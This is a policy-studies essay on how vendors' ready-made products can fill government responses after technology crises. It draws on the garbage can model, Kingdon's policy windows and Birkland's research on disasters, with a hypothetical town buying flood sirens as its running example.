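# How ready-made products fill the policy response after a technology crisis

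## The question and the terms it needs

A technology crisis is a disaster, breakdown or attack in which a technical system fails and people are harmed or plainly could have been. For example, a dam gives way, a payment network stops, or software does something its makers never intended. Governments usually respond within weeks or months by passing a law, issuing a rule or spending money while the public is still paying attention, often before engineers have worked out what went wrong. Sometimes they choose a product that a firm was already selling before the incident, such as a scanner, a monitoring program or a set of sirens. What decides which measure a government adopts, and how often is it one already on sale? Neither question has a settled answer, and scholars of public policy still disagree about whether problems or solutions usually come first.

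A ready-made product is a good, service or piece of software that a firm had already developed and put on sale before the incident it is meant to address. US purchasing rules use a narrower definition, given in GovCWiki's *Commercially Available off-the-shelf (COTS) Item*, which covers only goods that firms sell in substantial quantities on the open market and offer to government without modification. A vendor is a firm that sells a ready-made product to government or to those whom government regulates. Regulated buyers matter because a rule requiring every bank to run a certain check, for example, creates customers at no cost to the treasury.

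### Two orders of events

Students of public policy learn to start from the problem. *Bardach's Eightfold Path*, a teaching page at California State University, Northridge, lists the policy scholar Eugene Bardach's steps: define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and "tell your story". The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they plan significant spending, uses much the same order. Officials first set out why government needs to act and what it wants to achieve. They then draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist, weigh each option's costs and benefits to society, and recommend one. They must keep "business as usual", meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued, on the shortlist as a benchmark. The guidance also favours objectives that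 name an outcome (fewer people drown) over those that name an output (the town has sirens), because several outputs can often serve the same outcome.

In the rival sequence, a firm already has a product to sell when an incident occurs, and somebody links the two. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, observed in 1984 that people often advocate a solution before they draw attention to the problem they attach it to. He was building on the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems and solutions move through an organisation separately until an occasion for decision brings them together. A policy window, in Kingdon's terms, is the short period when attention, a proposal and political will coincide. A focusing event can open a policy window. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) follows the disaster scholar Thomas Birkland in defining a focusing event as a sudden,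 relatively rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at virtually the same time.

Béland and Howlett argued in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016) that this second order "can commonly be the norm". One of their cases is the private pension account. Economists promoted it around the world after Chile adopted it in the early 1980s, and the World Bank endorsed it in 1994. Its supporters had been advocating it well before they presented it as an answer to worries about the cost of ageing populations. But Béland and Howlett concede that evidence for their wider theory is limited. They chose their cases to show that such campaigns exist, so the cases don't show how often the campaigns succeed.

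The closest thing to a count comes from ordinary management. For *The Conduct of Decision Making* (1986), Paul Nutt of Ohio State University reconstructed decisions from interviews with the executives involved. Executives sought packaged solutions from vendors or consultants in 30% of cases and tried to create something new in 15%. In 83% they fixed on a concrete solution early. Yet 62% of cases had started with a problem and then a search for an answer, while only 35% were driven by an executive's pet idea or a passing opportunity. Nutt read this as evidence against the garbage can model, or at least against its being the usual pattern. These figures support the textbook view that most decisions begin with a problem, but not its view that people then gather alternatives before settling on one.

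*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 356 decisions in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them in public agencies. Some 37% began from a ready-made idea, though not always a vendor's, and managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20%. These were day-to-day choices about equipment, pricing or staffing, made in a different setting from a cabinet meeting after a disaster. Nutt also found that managers take short cuts when they feel pressed for time, so the share of ready-made answers is probably higher after a crisis, though his data cannot confirm this.

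### Capture of the response

A vendor captures the policy response to a crisis when what it sells determines the content of the policy, so that the policy would have been different if the product had not existed. Making a sale after a disaster is not enough. The test is what government would have done after the same incident, with the same knowledge of its causes, if no product of that type had existed. If only one firm's version were missing, another firm might simply have won the contract. If government would have adopted the same policy anyway and had somebody build what it needed, the vendor only saved it time.

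Even if a policy would have been different without a product, the seller did not necessarily capture the policy. The response to an epidemic would look very different without an effective vaccine, yet few people would conclude that the manufacturer had captured it. A product may be on sale because it works. Other buyers have tried it, its price is public, and the seller can deliver it in weeks. *Part 12* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing, requires agencies to research the market and to buy commercial products when these are available to meet their needs. An official who buys off the shelf after a disaster may simply be following that rule.

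So we also need to test whether officials would still choose the product if they compared it with its rivals and the seller had no influence on how the problem was described. If they would, its merits explain the choice. If they would not, and the policy would also have been different without the product, it is fair to call the result capture.

Nutt's later figures support this caution about blaming ready-made products. When managers searched the market once for a packaged solution, 51% of their decisions were still in full use two years later, compared with 53% when they designed their own. None of the decisions failed when managers searched several times, learning in each round what was available and what they needed, but there were only nine such decisions. Nutt also measured success by whether the organisation kept using what it had chosen, which doesn't show whether the choice solved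 the problem. Still, how managers searched seems to have mattered more than whether the solution was ready-made.

Regulatory capture is an older idea, distinct from capture of the response. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. Typically, an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture of the response can happen in a single decision, and the seller may be unregulated and may have intended only to make a sale. The two overlap when a company sells the remedy for failures in its own regulated business.

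Bribery is less similar to capture of the response, because both parties to a bribe know that an official is taking something of value in return for a decision. Capture of the response can occur even when the officials are honest and the vendor believes everything in its brochure. Carpenter and Moss complain that people often equate regulatory capture with corruption. The confusion does similar damage here, because an investigator who looks for payments and finds none may conclude that nothing went wrong.

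Their rules of evidence are useful here. Someone who alleges regulatory capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and with enough effect to explain a good part of the move. Showing that an industry benefits proves very little. The economist Roger Noll, whom they quote, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The same is true of purchases, because the seller gains from each one.

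Carpenter and Moss are equally strict about suggestive documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the railways could make the commission useful to them. Scholars have long cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. In the same way, a sales memo that describes a disaster as a welcome opportunity is evidence only of what the seller expected.

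Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, adds that regulatory capture ranges from weak to strong, and suggests the purpose of the statute as one possible measure of the public interest. After a crisis there may be no statute yet, and the closest substitute is any objective officials wrote down before they met sellers.

### How strong a claim

People who argue over whether a vendor captured a response often mean different things. The mildest claim is that officials considered only what was available. This can happen without anyone pushing for it. A minister who must announce something by Friday picks from what suppliers can deliver, and nobody pitches a measure that nobody sells, such as more frequent inspections. Considering so few options probably does some harm even when the chosen product is decent, since in Nutt's 356 decisions, success rose from 56% to 70% when managers developed more than one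 option.

A stronger claim is that the seller shaped how government described the problem. DeLeo and colleagues note that the way people frame the issues an event reveals narrows the range of possible solutions, so whoever supplies the description does much to determine which solution is chosen. Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies now both draw attention to some issues over others and present their own platforms as essential to solving them.

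The specification, the list of requirements a product must meet before government will buy or fund it, shapes much of the policy response. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency may describe what it needs by function, performance or essential physical characteristics. A functional requirement such as "wake every household at night" leaves room for many products, but a list of physical characteristics may fit only one.

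The textbook procedure offers limited protection here because the UK government's guidance doesn't require officials who appraise a project to justify the programme it belongs to. This is reasonable, since it would be impractical to reargue the case for a railway each time an engineer chooses a signal. But once a minister has announced a siren programme, officials can compare sirens carefully without considering whether a different response would be better.

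The strongest claim is that, in the years after the purchase, government can no longer change course without the seller. This can happen through software licences. US agencies generally buy commercial software under the licence the seller offers to the public, as long as it is lawful and meets their needs. The seller does not have to give up rights to modify or reproduce the program unless both sides agree. These terms keep prices down and bidders interested, but they also let the seller control whether anyone can alter the system later. A government can become dependent in this way on a product it chose wisely, so its dependence is not evidence for or against the original decision.

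### A town buys sirens

A hypothetical town of 4,000 people lies below an old dam. One night the dam fails and nine people drown. Within two weeks the county engineer reports that a spillway gate had jammed, that nobody had inspected it for six years, and that the dam keeper saw the water rising at eleven o'clock but had no instructions about whom to call. Meanwhile an outdoor siren manufacturer has sent the mayor a price, a map of suitable sites and a draft specification. Five weeks after the flood the council buys fourteen sirens for $600,000, with control software on an annual licence, but does nothing about inspections.

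If sirens did not exist, the council would still have had the engineer's report, so it would probably have set an inspection schedule, given the keeper a list of telephone numbers, and perhaps arranged alerts to residents' phones. That is a different policy, so the product made a difference. If the council weighed sirens against those options, using the engineer's description of what happened, it might well choose them again for waking the town, because many people silence their phones at night. But sirens do nothing to keep the dam standing. The council can defend buying them. The sign of capture is that it set no inspection schedule, which would have cost little and which no firm had written to the mayor about.

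The verdict would be different if the engineer had found that a landslide broke the dam and that no inspection could have foreseen it. Warning people would then have been the main thing left to improve, and the sirens the council bought within five weeks, from a firm that happened to be ready, would have been the right response.

Written records could support the bolder claim that the seller also shaped how the problem was defined. Suppose the council's minutes describe the disaster as "a failure to warn". That phrase would be real evidence for the claim if it first appeared in the firm's letter and the specification required a type of horn that only this firm makes, but not if it came from the engineer.

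Six years later the county offers every town a free alert network. The town's sirens work only with the firm's software, which costs $40,000 a year, and new control units would cost $310,000. Keeping the software costs $200,000 over a five-year budget, so the town stays with a supplier it would no longer choose. No town official has taken a bribe, and there is no regulatory capture because the firm has no regulator.

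## The garbage can model of decisions, step by step

Some of the decisions that Nutt studied had no problem behind them. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen tried to explain how organisations come to make such decisions. Their paper contains a theory in words and a computer program meant to work out its consequences. The program leaves out the part of the theory that matters most for ready-made products, the people with something to sell.

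### Organised anarchies and their four streams

Cohen and colleagues wrote about "organised anarchies", their term for organisations with three features. The first is problematic preferences: members have vague or inconsistent goals and discover what they want partly by acting. The second is unclear technology: members do not understand how the organisation's work produces its results, so they rely on trial and error. The third is fluid participation: people come and go, and the time they give to any one decision varies.

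The model grew out of studies of universities, but Cohen and colleagues thought it describes part of every organisation's behaviour some of the time, most visibly in public bodies. They did not claim that it fully describes any organisation, so Nutt's finding that most decisions begin with a problem limits how widely the model applies but does not refute it. A government probably fits the model better in the weeks after a disaster than in an ordinary month, because engineers are still arguing about the cause and ministers who had never thought about dams are suddenly involved in the decisions.

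In such an organisation, four streams run more or less independently. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organisation, from pay and status to a crisis in the newspapers. Participants are the people who might take part in a decision. Choice opportunities are occasions that call for a decision, such as a contract to sign, a post to fill or money to spend. The fourth stream is solutions, which Cohen and colleagues introduce with "A solution is somebody's product."

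Cohen and colleagues used the computer as their example. Somebody already makes computers before a firm runs into trouble with its payroll, so the machine is "an answer actively looking for a question". They thought that people create needs in this way in decisions of every sort, not only in the market for consumer goods. They also noticed that, more innocently, people often cannot say what their question is until they have seen an answer. An accounts office, for instance, may only realise that its payroll is slow when somebody shows it a machine that does the job overnight.

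In the garbage can model, an occasion for making a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions as they produce them. The contents of a can depend on what people are throwing out at the time, which other cans are nearby, how the cans are labelled and how soon they are emptied. A solution and a problem may meet because they suit each other, or because they landed in the same can at the same time.

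Cohen and colleagues concluded that the garbage can process "does not resolve problems well". Levine, in *In defense of institutions as “garbage cans”*, sees more good in it. Levine imagines a professor who wants a new post in a particular field and justifies it one year by student demand and the next by the job market. Levine cares less about whether those reasons are sincere than about whether the post is worth having and whether the professor will help to make it work. Programmes depend on the people who carry them out, so an organisation benefits from having committed advocates with ideas ready. The argument applies only partly to vendors, because a university can hold a colleague to a promise for years, while a vendor's obligations usually end with the contract.

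### The rules of the simulation

Cohen and colleagues wrote a program in Fortran, an early programming language, to find out what happens when the streams run separately. Each run lasts 20 periods and involves 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision makers. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, in an order drawn at random beforehand. Once the organisation has made a choice, that choice closes for good.

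The program measures effort in units of energy, and the ten decision makers have a total of 5.5 units per period. It multiplies this energy by the solution coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how easy solutions are to find at a given time. Cohen and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.6 throughout, which leaves 5.5 × 0.6 = 3.3 effective units per period, or 66 over the whole run.

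The model has three levels of problem difficulty. Under light load each problem needs 1.1 units of energy, so all twenty need 22. Under moderate load each needs 2.2 (44 in all), and under heavy load 3.3 (66 in all). The organisation has just enough energy to solve everything under heavy load and three times what it needs under light load, so a shortage of total energy does not explain any problems left at the end.

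The organisation makes a choice once the effective energy spent on it reaches the total required by all the problems attached to it. In each period, the program assigns each decision maker and each problem to the one choice closest to a decision, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the energy required and the energy already spent.

The program also models how organisations restrict who deals with what. In an unsegmented organisation, any problem can come up at any choice. In a hierarchy, important problems can come up at many choices, and only they can come up at the important choices. In a specialised organisation, each problem can come up at only one choice. The same three patterns determine which choices decision makers can take part in. Decision makers can have equal energy, at 0.55 units each, or their energy can rise or fall with rank. Combining the three loads, three patterns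 for problems, three patterns for decision makers and three distributions of energy gives 81 organisations. Cohen and colleagues ran each with four different orders of arrival, for 324 runs.

A choice in these runs can end in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the attached problems until they have spent enough energy to make a decision that solves them. In a decision by oversight, a choice comes up while the problems are attached to other choices, and somebody makes it quickly. In a decision by flight, problems block a choice for a while and then move to another, so the organisation can make the original choice without solving them. When some problems leave and the decision solves the rest, Cohen and colleagues counted it as resolution, which they acknowledged slightly overstates how common resolution is.

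### One choice and three problems

At moderate load, each problem requires 2.2 units, so a choice with three problems attached needs 6.6. In the best case, all ten decision makers turn up and together supply 3.3 effective units each period. After the first period the choice is 3.3 units short and stays open. If the problems stay, the total reaches 6.6 in the second period, and the organisation makes the choice and solves all three problems.

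Now suppose that a new choice with no problems opens at the start of the second period. Each problem moves to the choice where the other problems still require the fewest units. On the old choice, the other two need 4.4 units and the organisation has spent 3.3, so the gap is 1.1. On the new choice the gap is zero, so all three problems move there. The 3.3 units already spent on the old choice now exceed its requirement of zero, and the program records a decision. The decision comes in the same period as in the first case but solves no problems. All three are now on the new choice, which needs 6.6 units, and the same thing can happen again if another empty choice opens in the third period.

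If only one problem had left, the old choice would have needed 4.4 units of energy. The second period would have brought the total supplied to 6.6, so the decision would have solved the two remaining problems with 2.2 units to spare.

The town below the dam can stand in for the organisation. The choice is the council's emergency budget, and the three problems are the missing inspections, the keeper who had no instructions and the residents who slept through the flood. If councillors keep all three problems in the budget discussions, the budget takes longer and deals with them. If the county announces an inquiry and the councillors refer all three to it, the budget no longer has to deal with them and passes at the next meeting.

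### What the runs showed

On average, a run ended with 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved, although the organisation left only 1.0 of its 10 choices unmade. Of the choices it made, 40% resolved a problem, and the rest ended in flight or oversight. A typical run therefore produced about nine decisions, fewer than four of which solved any problems. Part of the reason so many problems remained is that a closed choice does not reopen, so each decision that resolves nothing uses up one of the ten opportunities to solve a problem.

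In the runs by Cohen and colleagues, the share of choices that resolved problems depended on the load and on whether problems were free to move. The table gives these shares.

| Energy each problem needs | Any problem can reach any choice | Important problems reach more choices | Each problem can reach one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 units (light) | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| 2.2 units (moderate) | 4% | 27% | 60% |
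| 3.3 units (heavy) | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Resolution was most common when each problem could reach only one choice, because the problem could not move to another. But restricting access left problems waiting longer before they reached any choice, and in most cases it slowed decisions down. No structure that Cohen and colleagues tried kept both unsolved problems and waiting low. When any problem could come up at any choice but each decision maker handled only one choice, the organisation made virtually all its decisions but solved virtually none of its problems.

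In hierarchies, important choices that arrived early ended in flight or oversight 86% of the time, against 54% for unimportant choices that arrived equally early. Among late arrivals the difference was small (65% and 60%). In the program, "important" is only a rank that determines which people and problems may reach a choice. It does not represent lives or money at stake, so the 86% is not a forecast for cabinet meetings after a disaster. The figure does give some reason to doubt that a decision at the top of an organisation will be the one that deals with the problem.

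Cohen and colleagues also applied the model to American universities whose budgets were tightening. For large, rich universities, the resolution rate was 68% in good times, 21% when money first became short and 65% later, once the load had eased. They predicted that magazines would soon carry articles about President X, who took over such a university and guided it to peace and progress. In the model, the recovery happens without any action by a president. It is similarly hard to judge a product bought in the worst month of a crisis, because things may well have improved without it.

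### Solutions without sellers

None of these results involves a product. The verbal theory treats solutions as separate things that belong to somebody, like the computer, but the program reduces them to the coefficient of 0.6, which is the same for every problem and every choice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this simplification. Their conclusions held in an extra set of runs where the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.1 and rose again, but every problem still became harder or easier at the same time. In the program, no solution arrives on a particular date, suits one problem better than another, competes with a rival or has anybody promoting it.

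The simulation therefore supports the claim that an organisation following these rules will make many decisions that solve nothing, but not the claim that sellers' products win. In the example of the council's budget, the program would show that the budget passed, but not whether the money went on sirens, radios or something else. It also cannot help with the test for capture, because it contains no product to remove, and lowering the coefficient only makes every problem slower to solve.

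The private pension accounts that Béland and Howlett traced are better evidence that people with a ready-made solution look for a problem to attach it to than any of the model's 324 runs. Later policy writers gave the promoters of solutions a larger role. They include Kingdon, who adapted the model to the US federal government, and scholars of instrument constituencies, the networks that sustain a single policy tool. Organisation theory continued to neglect these promoters. In their introduction to *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a volume for the model's fortieth anniversary, Lomi and Harrison (2012) suggested that researchers explicitly model how participants, problems, solutions and occasions for decision depend on one another.

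### The lockstep objection

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) made a harsher criticism, about the decisions that the program does represent. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, they reran it and found that its agents move together. In the verbal theory, people and problems drift and meet more or less by chance. In the program, both go to whichever available choice is closest to a decision, so when nothing restricts them they all move to the same choice at once. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible, judged the verbal theory too weak a foundation for scientific progress, and called for a fundamental overhaul.

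Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain that when problems flee a choice, they always flee together, and the decision makers leave in the same period. The program then records a decision with no problem attached and nobody present, because the energy the decision makers spent earlier still counts. The worked example above has this defect because the rule that moves the three problems to the new choice also moves the ten decision makers there. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, rebuilt the program to make its steps visible and found a milder form of the same defect. In organisations without restrictions, the decision makers moved together, but the problems did so only occasionally.

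Olsen replied in 2001, according to Fioretti and Lomi, that he and his co-authors had designed the program this way to convey a familiar experience, in which members of an organisation meet the same problems at one meeting after another and never solve them. He also protested that the critics' plan to rescue the theory was contrary to its spirit and rested on a narrow idea of good political science. Fioretti and Lomi accept that the experience is real but side with the critics on method. They argue that a simulation can explain why people keep meeting the same problems only if that result comes out of its rules, and here the designers had put it in. This seems right, and it weakens the original figures. The sociologist John Padgett, whom Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020) quote in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, thought the herding was inessential but consistent with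 the verbal theory, and he agreed that it drove a number of the results.

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested whether people behave as the rule assumes by putting human subjects in the place of the simulated decision makers. Groups of four faced eight choices and sixteen problems over ten periods, and each group played ten rounds. Most subjects followed the 1972 rule most of the time. According to Glynn and colleagues' summary, people went to the choice closest to a decision 57% of the time and the one furthest from it 34% of the time. Picking at random solved more problems than either the human subjects or the original rule did. So real people herd less than the program's agents do, but they still solve fewer problems because of it.

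There is also some evidence that flight occurs at work. Takahashi (2023), in *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon*, describes coining that Japanese word for a questionnaire meant to detect decisions by flight. Businesspeople at first denied that this happened, but their survey answers confirmed it. A questionnaire can establish that the habit exists, but it is weaker evidence of how many decisions end that way.

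### What later versions add

Fioretti and Lomi also rebuilt the model, making people, choices, problems and solutions four types of agent that move at random over a grid. Each solution has its own level of efficiency. When a person, a choice and a solution land on the same square with no problem there, they make a decision by oversight. When a problem is there too, the people resolve it if their energy, multiplied by the solution's efficiency, is enough. Otherwise the choice stays blocked until some problem moves to another choice.

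Most decisions were still made by oversight, whatever settings Fioretti and Lomi tried, and important choices were still less likely to solve problems. About 63% of participants' encounters with problems were with ones they had met before, compared with about 15% for solutions. Five of the eight findings from 1972 survived, but the finding that important problems get solved first did not. The result on oversight calls for some caution because it follows almost directly from the assumption that everything moves at random. Fioretti and Lomi explain that three things are more likely to land on the same square than four.

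In this version, a decision by oversight does involve somebody adopting a solution with no problem in sight, which is closer than anything in the 1972 program to buying a product before finding a use for it. But the solutions still have no owners, and the agents have no memories or preferences. Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts (2012), supplied some of what was missing in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*. They built three models that combine chance with people of limited rationality who have preferences. The outcomes could look chaotic in the short run, but they followed predictable patterns that depended on how far people's preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes. In one of the models, timing also shaped decisions, but only where people's preferences imposed some order as well. This is a useful correction to the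 picture of pure accident, because a vendor is a participant who knows what it wants.

Glynn and colleagues instead treated the organisation as a queue. Problems arrive at random, at an average rate λ. Each of *c* people takes a random amount of time, averaging 1/μ, to solve a problem, and whoever is free first takes the next problem in line. If λ is at least *c*μ, the queue grows without limit. With only one person solving problems, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is 1/(μ − λ).

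Suppose the official can clear one problem a day. If a problem arrives every second day on average, each takes two days from arrival to solution. If nine arrive every ten days, each takes ten days, although the official still has a little time to spare. A rush of work therefore causes long delays well before it exceeds what the organisation can handle.

One remedy is to leave some problems unsolved. In one version of the model, the office limits how many problems can wait and drops any others that arrive. With a limit of two in the busy example, Glynn and colleagues' formulas imply that the office drops about one problem in five and the official finishes the rest after about two days on average instead of ten. They found the same trade-off when problems lapse after waiting too long. Flight and oversight make an organisation faster and more predictable but leave more problems unsolved. Employees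 may have their own reasons for avoiding some problems. Glynn and colleagues mention a telephone operator with a quota who cuts off a caller, seemingly by accident, when the request looks likely to take a long time. Skipping a manager's approval also saves time, but Glynn and colleagues warn that unapproved answers may not fit what the organisation wants.

The model represents a solution only as a length of time, so it leaves out the people who sell solutions. It does show why an official might sincerely welcome a ready-made product. If the product lets a busy official work 10% faster, the average wait falls from ten days to five, a far larger gain than the same product would bring in a quiet month. The calculation assumes that the product solves the problem, which a buyer in a hurry has little time to check.

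Glynn and colleagues point out that social movements, investors and the media can keep a problem on an organisation's agenda by pressing for action. A council might let a faulty spillway gate drop off the agenda in an ordinary year, but is unlikely to do so in the month after nine people have drowned. Councillors then need a decision that visibly addresses the problem, which probably makes them more receptive to anyone offering a ready-made solution.

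## How an incident opens a short period for new policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon applied the garbage can model, first used to describe universities, to the US federal government. He wanted to know why the government takes up one subject and ignores another that seems just as pressing. Over four years he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. He kept the central idea of the 1972 paper, that problems and solutions have separate histories, and reworked most of the rest. Scholars call the result the multiple streams framework.

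### Problems, policies and politics

Kingdon's problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. They learn of these conditions from statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and disasters. A bad figure alone is rarely enough to make officials see a condition as a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that unemployment of 10% attracts little notice in a country where it is always 10%, while a jump from 6% to 10% becomes a public problem.

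The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists in universities, budget offices, congressional staffs and interest groups float, criticise and revise them, often for years, in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values, and acceptable to the public and elected politicians. The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, the balance among interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

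Cohen and colleagues had also treated participants and occasions for decision as streams. In Kingdon's version, people can work in any of the three streams, and the occasion for decision becomes the policy window. Kingdon also had policy entrepreneurs bring problems and solutions together, where the 1972 simulation had used a rule about energy. In a 2003 passage that the web page *Coupling* reproduces, Nikolaos Zahariadis credits him with avoiding the complaint that the simulation had no human element.

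Kingdon remarked that "advocacy of solutions often precedes the highlighting of problems." This is partly because the streams move at different speeds. Public attention can shift in a day, but specialists need years to make a proposal acceptable, so anyone who starts work after the disaster will usually be too late. People also develop proposals for reasons unrelated to the problem, such as justifying an agency's existence or helping a candidate win.

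A ready-made product has an advantage here even if its seller never lobbies a minister. It has a price and somebody can demonstrate it, so it easily passes the tests of cost and feasibility. It may do worse on the others. For example, specialists who have spent ten years arguing for dam inspections may not welcome a siren instead.

### When a window opens and closes

Kingdon traced windows to changes in the problem stream, such as a disaster or a worsening statistic, or in the politics stream, such as a new government or a shift in public mood. Some windows, such as the annual budget, are predictable. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a window may also open when a solution becomes more acceptable, which would let a vendor create its own opportunity by improving its product.

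Even a large disaster may not hold officials' attention for long. Kingdon thought it needed to reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Cairney and Zahariadis also draw from his work the point that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, the products already on the market affect which problems officials keep discussing. After the imaginary dam failure, officials would keep discussing the residents who slept through the flood, because companies sell sirens, but they might stop discussing the missing inspections.

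Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close. The crisis passes, an important official leaves, people conclude that the effort is making no progress, or no single proposal emerges. A window also closes when the problem seems to have been dealt with, and buying something is one of the quickest ways to make it seem so. Once the council has ordered its sirens, councillors can tell residents that they have acted, and they no longer listen to the person who wants an inspection schedule.

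Policy entrepreneurs try to use the window before that happens. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. His definition covers anyone who invests time, money or reputation in a proposal, including politicians, officials, lobbyists and vendors. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, stresses framing the problem and having a solution ready before attention arrives. Persistence and access to people in power also help, because most attempts fail. In one Canadian study that Cairney and Zahariadis mention, an entrepreneur kept municipal emergency planning on the agenda after a near-emergency and won about $100,000 for equipment. That sum is small, but it is similar in size to many purchases that national newspapers would not report.

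### Starting from the problem or from the solution

Zahariadis distinguishes consequential coupling, in which policymakers identify a problem and then search for a solution, from doctrinal coupling, in which they already want a particular policy and look for a problem to justify it. He expects consequential coupling when a window opens in the problem stream, and doctrinal coupling when it opens in the politics stream, typically because a party has won an election and wants to carry out its programme.

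On this account, a disaster should favour people who start from the problem, which counts against the suspicion that crisis responses are mostly products whose sellers were looking for a use for them. But the distinction is about where policymakers start, not how widely they search for solutions. If a hurried minister starts from the problem but considers only products already on sale, the coupling is consequential and a seller still supplies the answer.

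A disaster can also disguise doctrinal coupling, because officials can attach to a real event a problem that their favoured policy would solve. To distinguish this from a response to a problem the disaster exposed, an investigator needs to know when each problem entered the discussion and whether the facts of the event pointed to it. Thomas Birkland's work on disasters is directly relevant to the second question.

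### Attention, new law and learning

Birkland's full definition of a focusing event adds that the event may only reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. Because officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, officials and industries have no head start in preparing an explanation. An epidemic that spreads over months fits this definition poorly.

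In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to congressional committees. The policy response to an event depended heavily on who was already organised around the issue. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 broke a deadlock over oil-spill liability that had lasted since the 1970s, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused at least as much alarm but led to no comparable statute. Supporters of nuclear power pointed out that the reactor's containment had held, while opponents argued that the accident should not have happened at all.

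For *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland classified *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002, 376 on hurricanes and 345 on earthquakes. Only 13 of the hurricane stories ran when there was no current or recent hurricane, while 210 of the earthquake stories ran without a current or recent earthquake. Journalists therefore kept covering earthquake risk between events, and some wrote about the science. Yet only 5% of hurricane stories and 9% of earthquake stories mentioned mitigation, which means reducing damage in advance through measures such as building codes and limits on construction in floodplains. One newspaper's coverage is a rough measure of the public agenda and a poor measure of what officials were discussing, but the figures suggest that readers heard far more about recent storms than about preventing future damage.

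Federal spending followed a similar pattern. A 1988 law allowed the federal government to add mitigation money after a disaster, equal to 10% of certain repair grants. From then until mid-1996, this spending came to less than 2% of general disaster relief. Congress raised the percentage after the Midwest floods of 1993 and also helped owners to sell flood-prone property. Communities still qualified only after a disaster, although specialists agreed that mitigation should come first. A 2005 study estimated benefits of four dollars for each dollar spent on mitigation. In 2000 Congress created a fund for mitigation before disasters, but gave it too little money to prevent much damage. Immediate relief won more political credit, and Birkland concluded that lawmakers had adopted the idea of mitigation without officials changing their behaviour.

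Policymakers can respond to a disaster by buying equipment that does not address its cause. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, many officials suspected a bomb. Within months Congress had provided $144 million for commercially available baggage-screening equipment. Investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. The equipment may still have been worth buying, since a bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, but it did not reduce the risk of fuel-tank explosions.

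The attacks of September 11, 2001 had a larger effect of the same kind. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well. Intelligence, immigration control and military planning were more plausible failures. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. The FBI and CIA were better placed to prevent an attack, but they stayed outside the department because they had more political power to resist than FEMA did.

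Washington also paid state and local governments to buy specialised gear for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and defence contractors relabelled their work as homeland security. Birkland thought the new system relied too much on new and often unproven hardware, and on an untested belief that these firms understood terrorism. This is one scholar's reading of a reorganisation, with no comparison country. His evidence that attention moved away from natural hazards is stronger than his suggestion that the change weakened the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He concedes that the storm might have overwhelmed even the earlier FEMA.

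Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013). Sometimes government changes policy abruptly and learns nothing from the event. Sometimes it commissions a report that states the obvious or protects officials. Sometimes policy changes, but not as the investigators recommended. For example, the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the 9/11 Commission. A careful investigation may also lead to no change, as has happened in aviation safety.

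Only the remaining pattern, in which a thorough investigation leads to a change that fits its findings, counts as learning. Birkland's example is the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, after which NASA inspected heat shields more closely and acted to prevent falling foam from damaging the wings. He says that real learning does not happen "very often" but gives no count. His scheme is useful for studying ready-made products because it separates getting a problem noticed, getting a law passed and getting the cause right, and a vendor needs only the first two.

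### Three crisis laws and their earlier drafts

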